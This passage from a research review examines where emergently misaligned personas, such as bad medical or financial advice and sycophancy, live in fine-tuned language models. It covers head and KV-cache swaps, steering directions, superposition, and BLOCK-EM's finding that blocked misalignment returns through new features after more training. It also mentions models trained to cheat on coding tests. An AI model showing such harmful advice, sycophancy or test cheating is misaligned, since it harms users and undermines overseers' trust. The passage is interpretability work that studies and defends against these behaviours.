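The three recurring heads could still do different things in each model. To test this, Haseeb and Tahir copied the heads' outputs from one fine-tune, the donor $A$, into another, the target $M$. They measured $S$, the average log-probability per token of a fixed misaligned answer minus that of a fixed aligned one, and calculated how much of the heads' effect the donor restored:

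$$\text{recovery}=\frac{S_{A\to M}-S_{B\to M}}{S_{M}-S_{B\to M}}$$

Here $S_{A\to M}$ is the target's score with the donor's heads, and $S_{B\to M}$ is its score with the base model's heads. A recovery of 1 means the donor's heads work as well as the target's own. The finance model, for example, scored 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the base model's and 0.004 with the sports model's.

Average recovery ranged from 0.59 to 1.19. The finance and sports models' heads were almost perfectly interchangeable. The medical model's heads worked less well in the finance model (0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.81). The intervals for the other five pairs all include 1, but they are wide because each is based on eight or nine prompts.

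This is fairly good evidence that the three heads pass on similar signals in all three models. It would be stronger if the harmless medical model had been tested as a donor too. If its heads also restored the misaligned preference, the signal would have more to do with fine-tuning in general than with misalignment. The scores cover only fixed answers, all written by the medical fine-tune, so they don't show what the models would write after a transfer.

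On one of the nine prompts, the base model's heads made the misaligned answer more likely in all three fine-tunes. So the effect of these heads depends on the question, which is another reason to doubt that misalignment always grows as more of them switch on.

Haseeb and Tahir say that their experiment does not show that the set is minimal. They fixed the group size at five in advance and never tried smaller groups on written answers. A group of five has only 31 non-empty subsets, so testing them all at the same scale would take 4,464 answers per fine-tune. The obvious subset to start with is the three recurring heads, which they tested only on the fixed answers.

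### From 1,008 units to 17 heads

A researcher working alone ran a broader search on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The units were the model's 784 heads and 224 blocks of MLP neurons. The search had four steps:

1. Rank all 1,008 units by how much the adapter changed their weights, and keep the top 200.
2. Copy each of these from the base model into the fine-tuned model on its own. Keep the units that shift multiple-choice medical answers towards the safe option far more than the typical unit does (three robust standard deviations above the median).
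3. Test the remaining units on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, to catch any that damage the model.
4. Add the units one at a time, keeping each one only if the medical score improves and the science score stays above a set limit.

The search ended with 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP blocks. Together, the heads output 17 × 128 = 2,176 numbers per token. A judge model then rated written answers to 36 new medical questions, with no label showing which condition had produced each answer.

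| | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads from the base model | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| System prompt that asks for safe advice | 10 | 3 | 23 |

With 36 questions, the difference between 27 and 30 safe answers could easily be chance, but the difference between 3 and 27 is too large to be chance. The heads are therefore a removal set for bad medical advice, at least on questions like these. Because the questions are on the same subject as the training data, the result is weaker evidence about the broad persona that Haseeb and Tahir measured. For example, the 17 heads may not control bad advice about money.

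The experiment also lacks a random control where it matters most, on the written answers, so we don't know how many of the 24 additional safe answers an equally large random swap would have produced. On the multiple-choice questions, replacing 17 random units raised the margin in favour of the safe option (its raw score minus the unsafe option's) by 1.5 points, compared with 8.0 for the selected heads. But the selected heads also raised the margin on the science questions by 4.3 points, compared with 0.2 for the random units, so the base model's heads may have made the fine-tuned model more decisive about correct answers in general.

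The same search on Llama-3.1-8B at first stopped at five units and had little effect, because the limit on the science score had been carried over from Qwen and ruled out nearly every unit in Llama. After trying 13 settings, the researcher loosened the limit and got a set of 14 units, which raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30. The Llama base model gave 24. On the same questions, the edited Qwen model gave 25 safe answers and its base model gave 22. The removal result therefore holds in a second architecture, but the size of the set depends heavily on a setting the researcher chooses.

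Like Haseeb and Tahir's five, the 17 heads may not be the smallest set. The search never rechecks whether an early head is still useful after it has added later ones. Seventeen more runs, each leaving out one head, would show whether any head is unnecessary. Step 2 would also miss any "either" pair, because it tests one unit at a time.

### Changed weights and changed behaviour

The researcher describes the adapter as a rank-one update to an MLP output matrix, yet the search selected only attention heads. Among the units tested, those with larger weight changes tended to have slightly smaller effects on behaviour (rank correlation −0.167). The researcher takes this as a sign that fine-tuning built no new mechanism.

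Part of this account is inconsistent. An adapter on an MLP matrix leaves the weights of all 784 heads unchanged, so every head would score zero in step 1 and could get into the top 200 only through ties. Seventeen heads got through, which suggests that the adapters covered the attention matrices too. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) follows a published recipe for the same kind of fine-tune, which puts rank-32 adapters on every linear layer. If this model came from that recipe, an effect in its attention heads would not be surprising.

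The weak correlation is easier to believe, since a head's output can change a lot when only its input has changed. But it covers only the 200 units with the largest weight changes, because the others never had a behaviour score. A correlation over such a narrow range can be weak even if the two quantities are strongly related across all 1,008 units. Still, someone who edits the parts with the largest weight changes may edit the wrong ones. The search itself carries this risk, because its first step discarded the 808 units with the smallest weight changes.

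### Removing a direction and adding it

The researcher also tried to remove and install the bad advice using a single direction, which is the average difference between the two models' activations on the same medical prompts. The table shows the judge's ratings for 15 questions.

| | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned model, direction removed | 6 | 4 | 5 |
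| Base model | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Base model, direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Base model, random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 |

Removing the direction cut the number of unsafe answers from 12 to 5. Adding it to the base model produced two unsafe answers, one more than a random direction of the same length did. It also reduced the number of safe answers, but the random direction did too, by a smaller amount.

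The multiple-choice score did not match the model's written answers. Adding the direction at layer 15 reduced the margin in favour of the safe option from +25.1 to −0.2, while the random direction reduced it only to +19.9. By this measure the model had lost its preference for safe advice, yet most of the answers it wrote were still safe. The cautious system prompt also scored slightly higher than the safe examples (12.7 against 11.7), although the examples led to more than twice as many safe answers.

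*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) copied whole layers from an instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B into its pretrained base and found that the middle layers had the largest effect on the model's preference for approved answers. The study measured this preference only as a difference in log-probability on 80 pairs of answers, so the result may not carry over to what the model writes.

The evidence that the direction can't install bad advice is weak, though. The difference of three safe answers out of 15 between the real and the random direction could easily be chance, and chance could just as easily have hidden a larger difference. The two edits also differ, because removal takes out however much of the direction each token has, at one layer or at all of them, while installation adds a fixed amount at one layer.

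The researcher compared swapping 17 heads in one direction with applying a steering vector in the other. The direct test of an asymmetry would copy the same 17 heads from the fine-tuned model into the base model and read the answers. The researcher did not run this test, although it needs only one more condition on the same 36 questions.

### Is the frozen base the reason?

The researcher suggests that the bad behaviour is easy to remove because LoRA leaves the base model's weights in place, so restoring a few activations is enough to bring back the safe behaviour. The researcher also suggests that installing the bad behaviour is harder because fine-tuning only rearranged signals the model already had, so there is no small set of activations to add. Outside medicine, the two models chose the same most likely token 83% of the time. A crosscoder, a network trained to find features in two models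 at once, also found no features that belonged only to the harmful model.

The second half of this explanation conflicts with other results. Rao and colleagues installed misalignment with a single rank-one adapter, and Nadaf did it by adding directions at three layers. So compact edits can install a harmful persona, and the failure at layer 15 may come from the choice of direction, layer or strength.

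If the behaviour needed several components at once (the "both" pattern), removing it would also be easier than installing it, with or without frozen weights.

Loos and Eberle ran the best test so far because they swapped in both directions and scored what the models wrote. They swapped the key-value cache, which in Qwen2.5-7B holds 28,672 numbers per token, about thirteen times as many as the 17 heads' outputs. They tested three models and twelve behaviours, including sycophancy and the same three kinds of harmful advice.

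The largest swap replaced the cache for both the prompt and the answer as it was generated. With the medical fine-tune's cache, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the fine-tuned model and 0% for the base model alone. The rates are low partly because an answer counted as misaligned only if the judge rated it at least 4 out of 5 for "evil". Giving the fine-tuned models the base model's cache removed most or all of their misalignment.

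A large enough swap can therefore transfer the bad persona in both directions. This swap is very large, however, because the fine-tuned model processes every earlier token and the base model processes only the newest one.

The asymmetry returns with smaller swaps. When Loos and Eberle left out the last prompt token, the base model's cache still removed misalignment in Qwen, but the fine-tuned model's cache no longer installed it. They conclude that misalignment in this case requires both the altered cache and the altered weights that read it. Replacing either one is enough to remove it, which is the "both" pattern again.

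They also found the opposite asymmetry, with the behaviour easier to install than to remove in some models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer English questions in German, using different learning rates (the size of each training step). At every learning rate, the fine-tuned model's cache made the base model answer in German 78% to 97% of the time. The base model's cache stopped the fine-tuned model from answering in German at the usual rate, but 64% of the answers stayed German at ten times that rate, and 86% did at twenty times. The results at these higher rates would be expected if the cache and the weights could each produce the behaviour alone.

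Frozen weights also don't seem to explain why misalignment is easier to remove than to install, because the difference remained when Loos and Eberle fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Between 5% and 8% of the fine-tuned models' answers were misaligned, and this fell to at most 2% when they used the base models' cache for the prompt. When the base models used the fine-tuned models' cache for the prompt, at most 1% of their answers were misaligned.

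The researcher who ran the 17-head search said two results would count against the frozen-base explanation: a reverse swap that installs the behaviour, and a full fine-tune that is just as easy to repair. Loos and Eberle came close to both results, but they swapped whole caches instead of a few heads. Swapping a small set of heads might still remove misalignment but not install it.

For other properties, which model to copy from depends on what the experimenter transfers. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions. Activations that carry factual knowledge almost always worked when copied from the pretrained model into the post-trained one, but often failed in reverse. The activation vector for refusing harmful requests transferred only from the post-trained model to the pretrained one. An asymmetry found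 for one behaviour therefore does not reliably predict what will happen with another.

### When the signal arrives but the persona doesn't

An edit can also give a model the internal signal of a target persona without changing the character it expresses. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to give one model, Llama-3.1-8B, two personas, a terse nurse and an anxious programming graduate, and swapped key/value caches between them. They then counted phrases typical of the graduate, such as "um" and "I'm so sorry", in the nurse's text after the swap.

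| Layers swapped | Closeness of stored values to the graduate's | Typical phrases per 100 words | Variety of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.91 | none | not listed |
| 9–20 | 0.89 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| 21–31 | 0.84 | 10.5 | 0.39 |
| All | 0.94 | 24.8 | 0.65 |

The first column of numbers gives similarity to the graduate's stored values minus similarity to the nurse's, within the swapped layers. This difference is high in every row, but only swapping the middle layers transferred the persona and kept the wording varied. Swapping the early layers produced none of the graduate's phrases, and swapping the late ones made the text very repetitive. This is another case in which relying on an internal score would have misled the experimenter, though the evidence is thin because it comes from one pair of personas, one question and ten short answers per condition.

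In the same study, when the experimenters pushed layer 24 or 28 towards the graduate, the model's activations moved back by almost the same amount at the next step, which may explain why adding a vector fails. This could happen without any mechanism that counteracts the edit, because each new token starts again from the first layer, and a push at layer 28 can reach it only through the keys and values of later layers. Steering usually adds its vector at every token, which makes up for much of this.

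### Which tokens a swap needs

The two head searches replaced outputs at every token, which may be far more tokens than it takes to produce the persona. Loos and Eberle extended the swapped part of the cache one token at a time and measured how close the model's predictions came to those of the fine-tuned model. The predictions shifted in jumps. For the harmful fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B, the words of the user's question made little difference, but there was a large jump at the formatting tokens between the question and the answer, especially the last one.

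Those formatting tokens are the same in every training example, and Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning encodes the behaviour at positions that are always present. Their measure compares predictions on fixed answers, so it shares some weaknesses with the multiple-choice score. But the swap also produced noticeably more misaligned answers when it included the last prompt token.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found that which tokens matter most depends on how widely a behaviour spreads. They trained models to mention goblins or to cheat on coding tests under different system prompts, then replaced the residual stream at one layer with that of the model before this training. If the behaviour appeared only under its own training prompt, replacing the activations at the system-prompt tokens weakened it most. If it spread to other prompts, the tokens that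 open the assistant's turn mattered more. The effects were largest in the middle layers. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) also describes a swap of this kind at the prompt tokens, as weak evidence that misalignment depends on them.

A broad persona might therefore need a swap at only a few positions. An experimenter could repeat the 17-head swap only at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. If the answers stayed safe, the edit would overwrite 2,176 numbers at each of a few tokens instead of at every token of the prompt and answer. The search for the fewest heads could then start from those positions. Each test would also take less compute, because the base model would not have to run while the answer is being written.

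## Why different searches find different sets

Two searches for the parts of Qwen2.5-7B that control sycophancy found sets with no heads in common. Izawa and colleagues steered the trait with three heads in layer 20. The researcher who ran the 17-head search also searched for sycophancy, and ended with nine heads in layers 10 to 16 plus three blocks of MLP neurons. These results don't contradict each other outright, because the experimenters scored components differently, edited them differently and asked the model different questions. Searches can also find different sets because of the network itself. Its neurons may have other functions, some heads may be able to replace others, and several sets of the same size may work equally well.

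### Neurons that belong to several features

A network can store more features than it has neurons if each feature is a direction in the activations instead of a single neuron. Elhage and colleagues described this arrangement, superposition, in 2022. It works as long as only a few features are active at once.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent sycophancy, humour and arithmetic. It can place them at equal angles:

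$$u_{\text{syc}}=(1,\,0),\qquad u_{\text{hum}}=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad u_{\text{arith}}=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

A later layer measures a feature by taking the inner product of the activations with that feature's vector. If only sycophancy is active, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a later neuron that ignores negative inputs responds only to the first. If sycophancy and arithmetic are active together, their readings are each only 0.5, so the scheme works poorly when features often coincide.

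The table shows how strongly the later layer reads each feature when only that feature is active, before and after an experimenter switches off a neuron.

| Active feature | Neither neuron off | Neuron 1 off | Neuron 2 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Humour | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Switching off neuron 1 removes sycophancy but also weakens humour and arithmetic by a quarter. Neuron 1 is therefore a removal set if the experimenter accepts that loss, but with a stricter limit on lost arithmetic, this layer has no removal set.

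Removing the sycophancy direction would do the same damage here as removing neuron 1, because the two are the same direction. Removing one direction leaves a share $1-c^2$ of another feature's reading, where $c$ is the cosine similarity between the two directions. The share is 0.75 at a similarity of −0.5 and 0.99 at 0.1. A residual stream with thousands of entries has room for many nearly perpendicular directions, so removing a persona's direction may affect other features less than removing a neuron would, although small losses could add up over many features.

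In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) measured how much personas overlap inside Llama-3-8B. They gave the model statements that match a persona and statements that don't, then searched the 4,096 activations in the last layer for the ones that best separate the two groups.

| | Personas | Activations shared by all | Activations unique to one persona |
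|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical views | 5 | 719 (17.6%) | 15 to 57 |
| Political views | 4 | 386 (9.4%) | 84 to 227 |
| Personality traits | 5 | 312 (7.6%) | 62 to 209 |

The overlap between ethical views is probably not due to chance. Five random sets would share that many activations only if each covered about 70% of the layer. But some of the shared activations may respond to what all the matching statements have in common, such as affirming a view instead of rejecting it. Cintas and colleagues also made no edits, so the overlap doesn't show that removing one persona would damage another.

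### Stable heads and specific neurons

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested for such damage with six tasks, including addition, school science questions and the sentences about Mary and John. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they scored every unit on each of 1,000 examples. The task's circuit consists of the units that scored in the top 10% on at least half of those examples. They then set the units in each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of every task.

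The table gives two numbers in each cell because they repeated the experiment with two scoring methods.

| | Heads and whole MLP layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's list that the circuit covers | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when the circuit is the task's own | 0.7, 5.4 points | 29.4, 26.8 points |

The second row compares removing a task's own circuit with removing the circuits of the other five tasks. With the coarse units, the same components matter for most examples of a task, but removing another task's circuit does almost as much harm as removing the task's own. With neurons, a circuit is specific to its task, but few neurons matter for most examples. Wei and colleagues similarly found that the neurons for a personality trait change with the topic.

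The result for coarse units is less discouraging for persona research than it looks, because whole MLP layers cause much of the overlap and none of the six tasks is a persona. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers. One of the three shared heads attended mainly to the marker that opens every text. A search restricted to heads might therefore find more specific sets.

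One way to address superposition is to search for the features themselves. Li and Subramani tried this on Gemma-2-2B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Their circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits but only slightly more consistent, so finer units have not yet solved the problems of specificity and consistency together.

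### Backups and counterweights

Removing a component can change what the other components do. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it to cope with losses.

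In GPT-2 small, three heads help write the correct name in the sentence about Mary and John. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's margin for the correct name by only 0.28 out of 2.57, because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Backups should produce this pattern, but the six sycophancy heads in *Gotta Catch them all* did not show it.

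Scoring heads one at a time misses backups, as it does any "either" pair. Suppose head A gives a trait score of 80, head B would keep it at 70 if A were missing, and head C does nothing. Removing B alone or C alone changes nothing. With A already gone, removing B lowers the score from 70 to 10, while removing C still has no effect. Gong and colleagues therefore score each head $u$ by how much its effect grows once a known set $S$ is missing:

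$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S)=\mathcal{E}\big(z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big)-\mathcal{E}\big(z_{\varnothing}-z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

Here $z_M$ is the vector of the model's raw token scores after removing the set $M$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change, with more weight on likely tokens. In the example, the growth would be 60 points for B and none for C. Gong and colleagues also prove that in some networks, no measurement of a single component in the intact model can distinguish B from C.

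A ranking that put all eight known backups above the other heads would get 1, and a random ranking would get 0.5. Ranking heads by the score got 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that looks only at the intact model. Removing other groups of three heads that did similar damage lowered the result to 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is damaged.

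This is the best method so far for dealing with compensation, and it needs only two runs per candidate, or about 1,600 for all the heads in Qwen2.5-7B. An experimenter could remove the three heads that Izawa and colleagues found and see which others become important. But the method needs a known set to start from, and Gong and colleagues tested it on next-token predictions, whereas a persona develops over a whole answer.

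In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) doubt that backups switch on at all. In their account, some components, which they call counterweights, oppose the removed component all the time, and removing it only ends that opposition. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the margin and a counterweight that responds to it subtracts 2, for a total of 3. Removing the neuron's signal removes both contributions, so the margin falls by 3 rather than 5, and the neuron looks less important than it is even though nothing has replaced it.

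To test this, they gave four models pairs of true and false statements. One or two neurons accounted for more than half of each model's preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal of these neurons and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later component $r$. They predicted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 when the main neurons have their usual values, 0 when their values no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they have the values for the opposite statement. A counterweight has a negative slope $\gamma_r$. A component that switches on only once $\lambda$ falls below a certain level would show a bend instead.

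Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted contributions fairly well at two doses in between. This is good evidence for a gradual response, though Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit too. They selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere in the network.

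Both accounts may be right about different heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. Heads that suppress copying gradually did so less, as counterweights would, while the net response of the backup heads grew. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads did not reproduce the backup response, so the backup heads must respond to changes that reach them by other routes.

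The distinction between backups and counterweights affects the size of a removal set. The set has to include backups, because they would otherwise maintain the persona. It can leave out counterweights unless the edit reverses the persona signal instead of just removing it, because a reversal would make counterweights support the persona.

### Misalignment that returns with more training

The backups in a finished network exist before the experimenter edits it, but further training can also give the network a new way to produce a persona. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried to prevent Llama-3.1-8B from becoming broadly harmful when fine-tuned on bad financial advice. They used a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features at layer 20.

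They first compared the original model with a harmful fine-tune and collected the 250 features that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most. They steered both models with each feature to see whether it could cause misalignment in the original and reduce it in the fine-tune. After testing the most promising ones at several strengths, they kept 20. They then repeated the fine-tuning with an added penalty:

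$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second penalizes the 20 features only when they move from their original-model values in the harmful direction. This penalty grows with the square of the movement, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

Without the penalty, 40% of the answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned after one pass through the training data. A strong penalty reduced this to 2.8%, although 12% of the answers were incoherent. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu also froze the layers above layer 20, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with hardly any loss of coherence. The model still learned to give bad financial advice. Blocking 20 random features did not reduce misalignment.

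They also varied the number of blocked features from 1 to 20. Misalignment dropped most sharply once they blocked about 13. Blocking only the three features added between 10 and 13 had little effect, so the drop seems to depend on the whole group. The result doesn't show that 13 is the minimum, because they didn't look for the best set of each size.

With longer training, the misalignment came back. After two passes at a penalty strength of 3,000, about 32% of the answers were misaligned. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 features had not returned to their harmful values. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then tested where the new route was:

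- Misalignment also returned when they froze all the layers above layer 20, so it didn't depend on changes there.
- It disappeared when they replaced the layer-20 activations of each generated token with those of the original model, so the signal must already be present at that layer.
- A new search at layer 20 found 20 more features that could steer misalignment, though less strongly (an average effect of 14 points, compared with 24 for the first set).

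Blocking a combined set of 100 features from both searches kept misalignment lower at every penalty strength tested. This is fairly good evidence that fine-tuning can produce much the same persona through different features of one layer. The training data rewarded harmful financial advice throughout, so training probably strengthened whatever mechanisms the penalty didn't block. A removal set found in one version of a model may therefore stop working after more training, and a developer would have to search again.

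### Where a persona is readable and where edits work

Many searches start with a probe, because training one takes much less compute than testing edits. Cintas and colleagues found that personas were easiest to tell apart in the last third of the layers in all three models they studied. In Llama-3-8B, the distance between the average activations for matching and non-matching statements about agreeableness grew from 0.40 in layer 1 to 27.57 in the last layer. Part of that growth may reflect larger activations in later layers. A score that doesn't depend on activation size rose less steeply, from 0.50 to 0.79 out of a maximum of 1.

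A persona can be easiest to read well after the layer that contributes most to it, because the residual stream is a running sum. Suppose layers 14, 16 and 18 add 3, 2 and 1 to the persona signal. The running totals are 3, 5 and 6, so a probe works best at layer 18, although layer 14 contributed most. An edit at layer 18 also leaves fewer later layers to respond to the change than an edit at layer 14.

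The researcher who ran the 17-head search compared probing each layer with damaging it. They switched sycophancy, agreeableness and risk-seeking on and off with system prompts and trained a probe for each trait at every layer. The sycophancy probe worked best at layer 21, and the other two at layer 20. The researcher then badly damaged one layer at a time by rounding its weights to two bits, and measured how often the model still chose the sycophantic one of two answers. Science questions served as a control.

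Damaging layer 19 lowered sycophancy from 97% to 55%, while the control lost 17 points. Damaging only the MLP in layer 18 lowered sycophancy to 44%, while the control lost 25 points. Agreeableness and risk-seeking did not fall more than the control at any layer. In a further test of whole attention and MLP parts, damaging the MLP in layer 18 had the largest effect relative to the control, lowering sycophancy by 28 points more. For attention layer 14, the difference was 25 points.

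The layers that matter come before the ones where a persona is most readable, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The researcher puts it at about six layers, which is true of attention layer 14, but the most damaging part, the MLP in layer 18, is only three layers before the peak. The evidence also comes from sycophancy alone, since the damage to the other two traits was no greater than the damage to the control.

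The search for single units then produced the set of nine heads and three blocks of MLP neurons. Setting all twelve to zero lowered sycophancy from 97% to 78%. Agreeableness, risk-seeking and the control each changed by three points or less, so the edit was fairly specific. The 19-point drop is about 40% of the way to indifference, since a model with no preference would choose the sycophantic answer half the time. The researcher describes the drop as a fifth of the trait. By either measure, the twelve units are a removal set only under a lenient threshold.

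Finding a part that matters doesn't always tell an experimenter where to edit, either. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) raised this problem for stored facts, and Li and Subramani cite it as evidence that knowing where a behaviour arises is not a straightforward guide to changing it. Localisation did help in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments, when they chose features by the effects of edits similar to the one they planned to make. Blocking the features that had changed most during fine-tuning reduced misalignment only partly, while blocking those that had passed the steering tests reduced it much more.

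### What the experimenter has to choose

Even a search that tests every candidate directly needs a value to put in place of the removed output. The dose from Ahmad and colleagues gives a way to compare the options. For a neuron with value $a$ on one text and $a'$ on its opposite, replacing the value with $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta},\qquad m=\frac{a+a'}{2},\qquad \Delta=a'-a$$

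Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on sycophantic text and 1 on neutral text, and its average over a large dataset is 1.5.

| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Midpoint between the two texts | 2 | 0 |
| Dataset average | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Value from the neutral text | 1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

Zeroing this neuron pushes it well past its neutral value. If its two values had been 1 and −1, zeroing would have put it at the midpoint. A search by zeroing therefore edits some neurons much more strongly than others, and it may rank a neuron highly for that reason alone. Li and Subramani still found stable coarse circuits and specific neuron circuits when they repeated their experiments with averages in place of zeros, so this problem doesn't undermine every conclusion.

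The scoring method can affect which components are found more than the task does. Li and Subramani used two methods that estimate the effect of patching a component without patching it. One multiplies the change in the component's activation by a gradient, and the other replaces the gradient with a different measure of how much the activation influences the output. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLP layers had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 would mean identical circuits. Two different tasks scored by the gradient method had an overlap of 0.56. A researcher who compares a sycophancy set from one paper with a humour set from another can't tell whether the difference comes from the personas or from the scoring.

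Results on personas conflict in a similar way. Izawa and colleagues found the same three top-scoring heads for every persona, whereas the researcher found almost separate sets for sycophancy, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Izawa and colleagues scored how far a head's output points along a persona vector, while the researcher scored how much damage removing the head caused. A head could write a general style signal for every persona without being necessary for any of them. But two noisy searches would also produce sets that barely overlap, and the earlier tests gave little evidence that any damage to agreeableness was specific to that trait.

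The set also depends on what the experimenter chooses to protect. In the researcher's search, the three units with the largest effect on sycophancy were heads in layer 0. Removing any one of them left the science score intact but lowered agreeableness from 99% to 51%, 57% or 82%, depending on the head. A search that checked only the science questions would have kept all three in the set.

The researcher also removed units for all three traits at once, and other traits appeared to get worse.

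| Share of answers that fit the trait | Before | After removing 17 units |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97% | 75% |
| Agreeableness | 99% | 87% |
| Conscientiousness | 95% | 74% |
| Psychopathy | 9% | 35% |
| Narcissism | 20% | 36% |
| Machiavellianism | 14% | 26% |

The researcher suggests that the polite assistant persona had been suppressing the darker traits. A simpler explanation is that the edit made the model choose more randomly between two answers, which would explain why every score moved towards 50% and why the control also lost seven points. Reading what the edited model writes would help to decide between the two explanations.

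Finally, the set depends on the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares 136 pairs of variants of the same task, using 600 prompts to find each circuit and 200 to test it. A circuit from one variant worked on the other in fewer than half of the pairs. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs whose circuits failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs whose circuits worked in both. These medians are close, so overlap is a poor guide to whether one set can replace another, and an experimenter has to test the set on the new prompts.

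### Many correct answers in one small network

There can be several answers even when everyone agrees on the units, the edit, the prompts and the score, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) show in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to test every possible circuit.

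Researchers found 85 circuits in a network that each compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed. They then tried to explain each circuit as a combination of logic gates. XOR can be expressed as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first is 1 and the second isn't, or the other way round", and a neuron's activations may fit a step in either version. Each circuit had 536 valid explanations on average, or about 45,500 in total.

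Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two ways of computing XOR and searching for groups of neurons that behave like the steps in each. In a match, changing a neuron's value has the same effect as changing the corresponding step. They found 159 perfect matches that they couldn't extend any further, including some for each way of computing XOR. By this test, we therefore can't say that the network uses one method and not the other.

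Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. A language model is far larger than these networks, which suggests more explanations, but it also has far more to do, which suggests fewer. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

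Méloux and colleagues counted every circuit that worked, so the 85 circuits are not all smallest sets, and many may contain unnecessary neurons. But they report that preferring the sparsest circuits could not single out one explanation in their experiments. Even two components are enough to produce a tie for the smallest set, as in the "either" and "both" pairs.

Whether such ties matter depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that any explanation that works may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a network. A developer who wants to remove sycophancy can likewise use whichever small set does the least damage. But a researcher who claims that sycophancy resides in three particular heads has to rule out the other sets of three.

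### Which obstacles a better search can overcome

Once an experimenter has fixed the units, the edit, the prompts and the limits on damage, there are only finitely many sets. If any of them works, there is a smallest size for a working set, though no fast method is sure to find it. More than one working set may have that size.

Compensation, misleading probes and inaccurate scores make a search overlook or misrank components, but a better search can deal with them. Searching again after each removal reveals backup components, and testing the top candidates by editing them corrects errors from scores and probes. Superposition is harder to deal with. Finer units may separate a persona from arithmetic, but if they don't, there may be no set of any size that controls the persona without exceeding a strict limit on lost arithmetic.

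Experimenters who choose different prompts, replacement values or things to protect are solving different problems, so no search can settle their disagreement over those choices. They can still test each other's sets. For sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, they would set the three heads in layer 20 to zero and ask the researcher's two-choice questions, then steer the nine earlier heads and grade what the model writes. If each set worked only under the conditions of its own search, neither would be the set that controls sycophancy in general.

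A better search doesn't remove ties between equally small sets, but an experimenter can look for them. They would rerun the search once for each member of a working set, excluding only that member each time. For the 17 heads, that takes 17 more searches. If any of them found another working set of 17 or fewer heads, the original would not be the only smallest set. If none did, that would be some evidence that the original is unique, but not proof, because a greedy search can miss working sets.

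## Learned features, decomposed weights and models trained to keep behaviours separate

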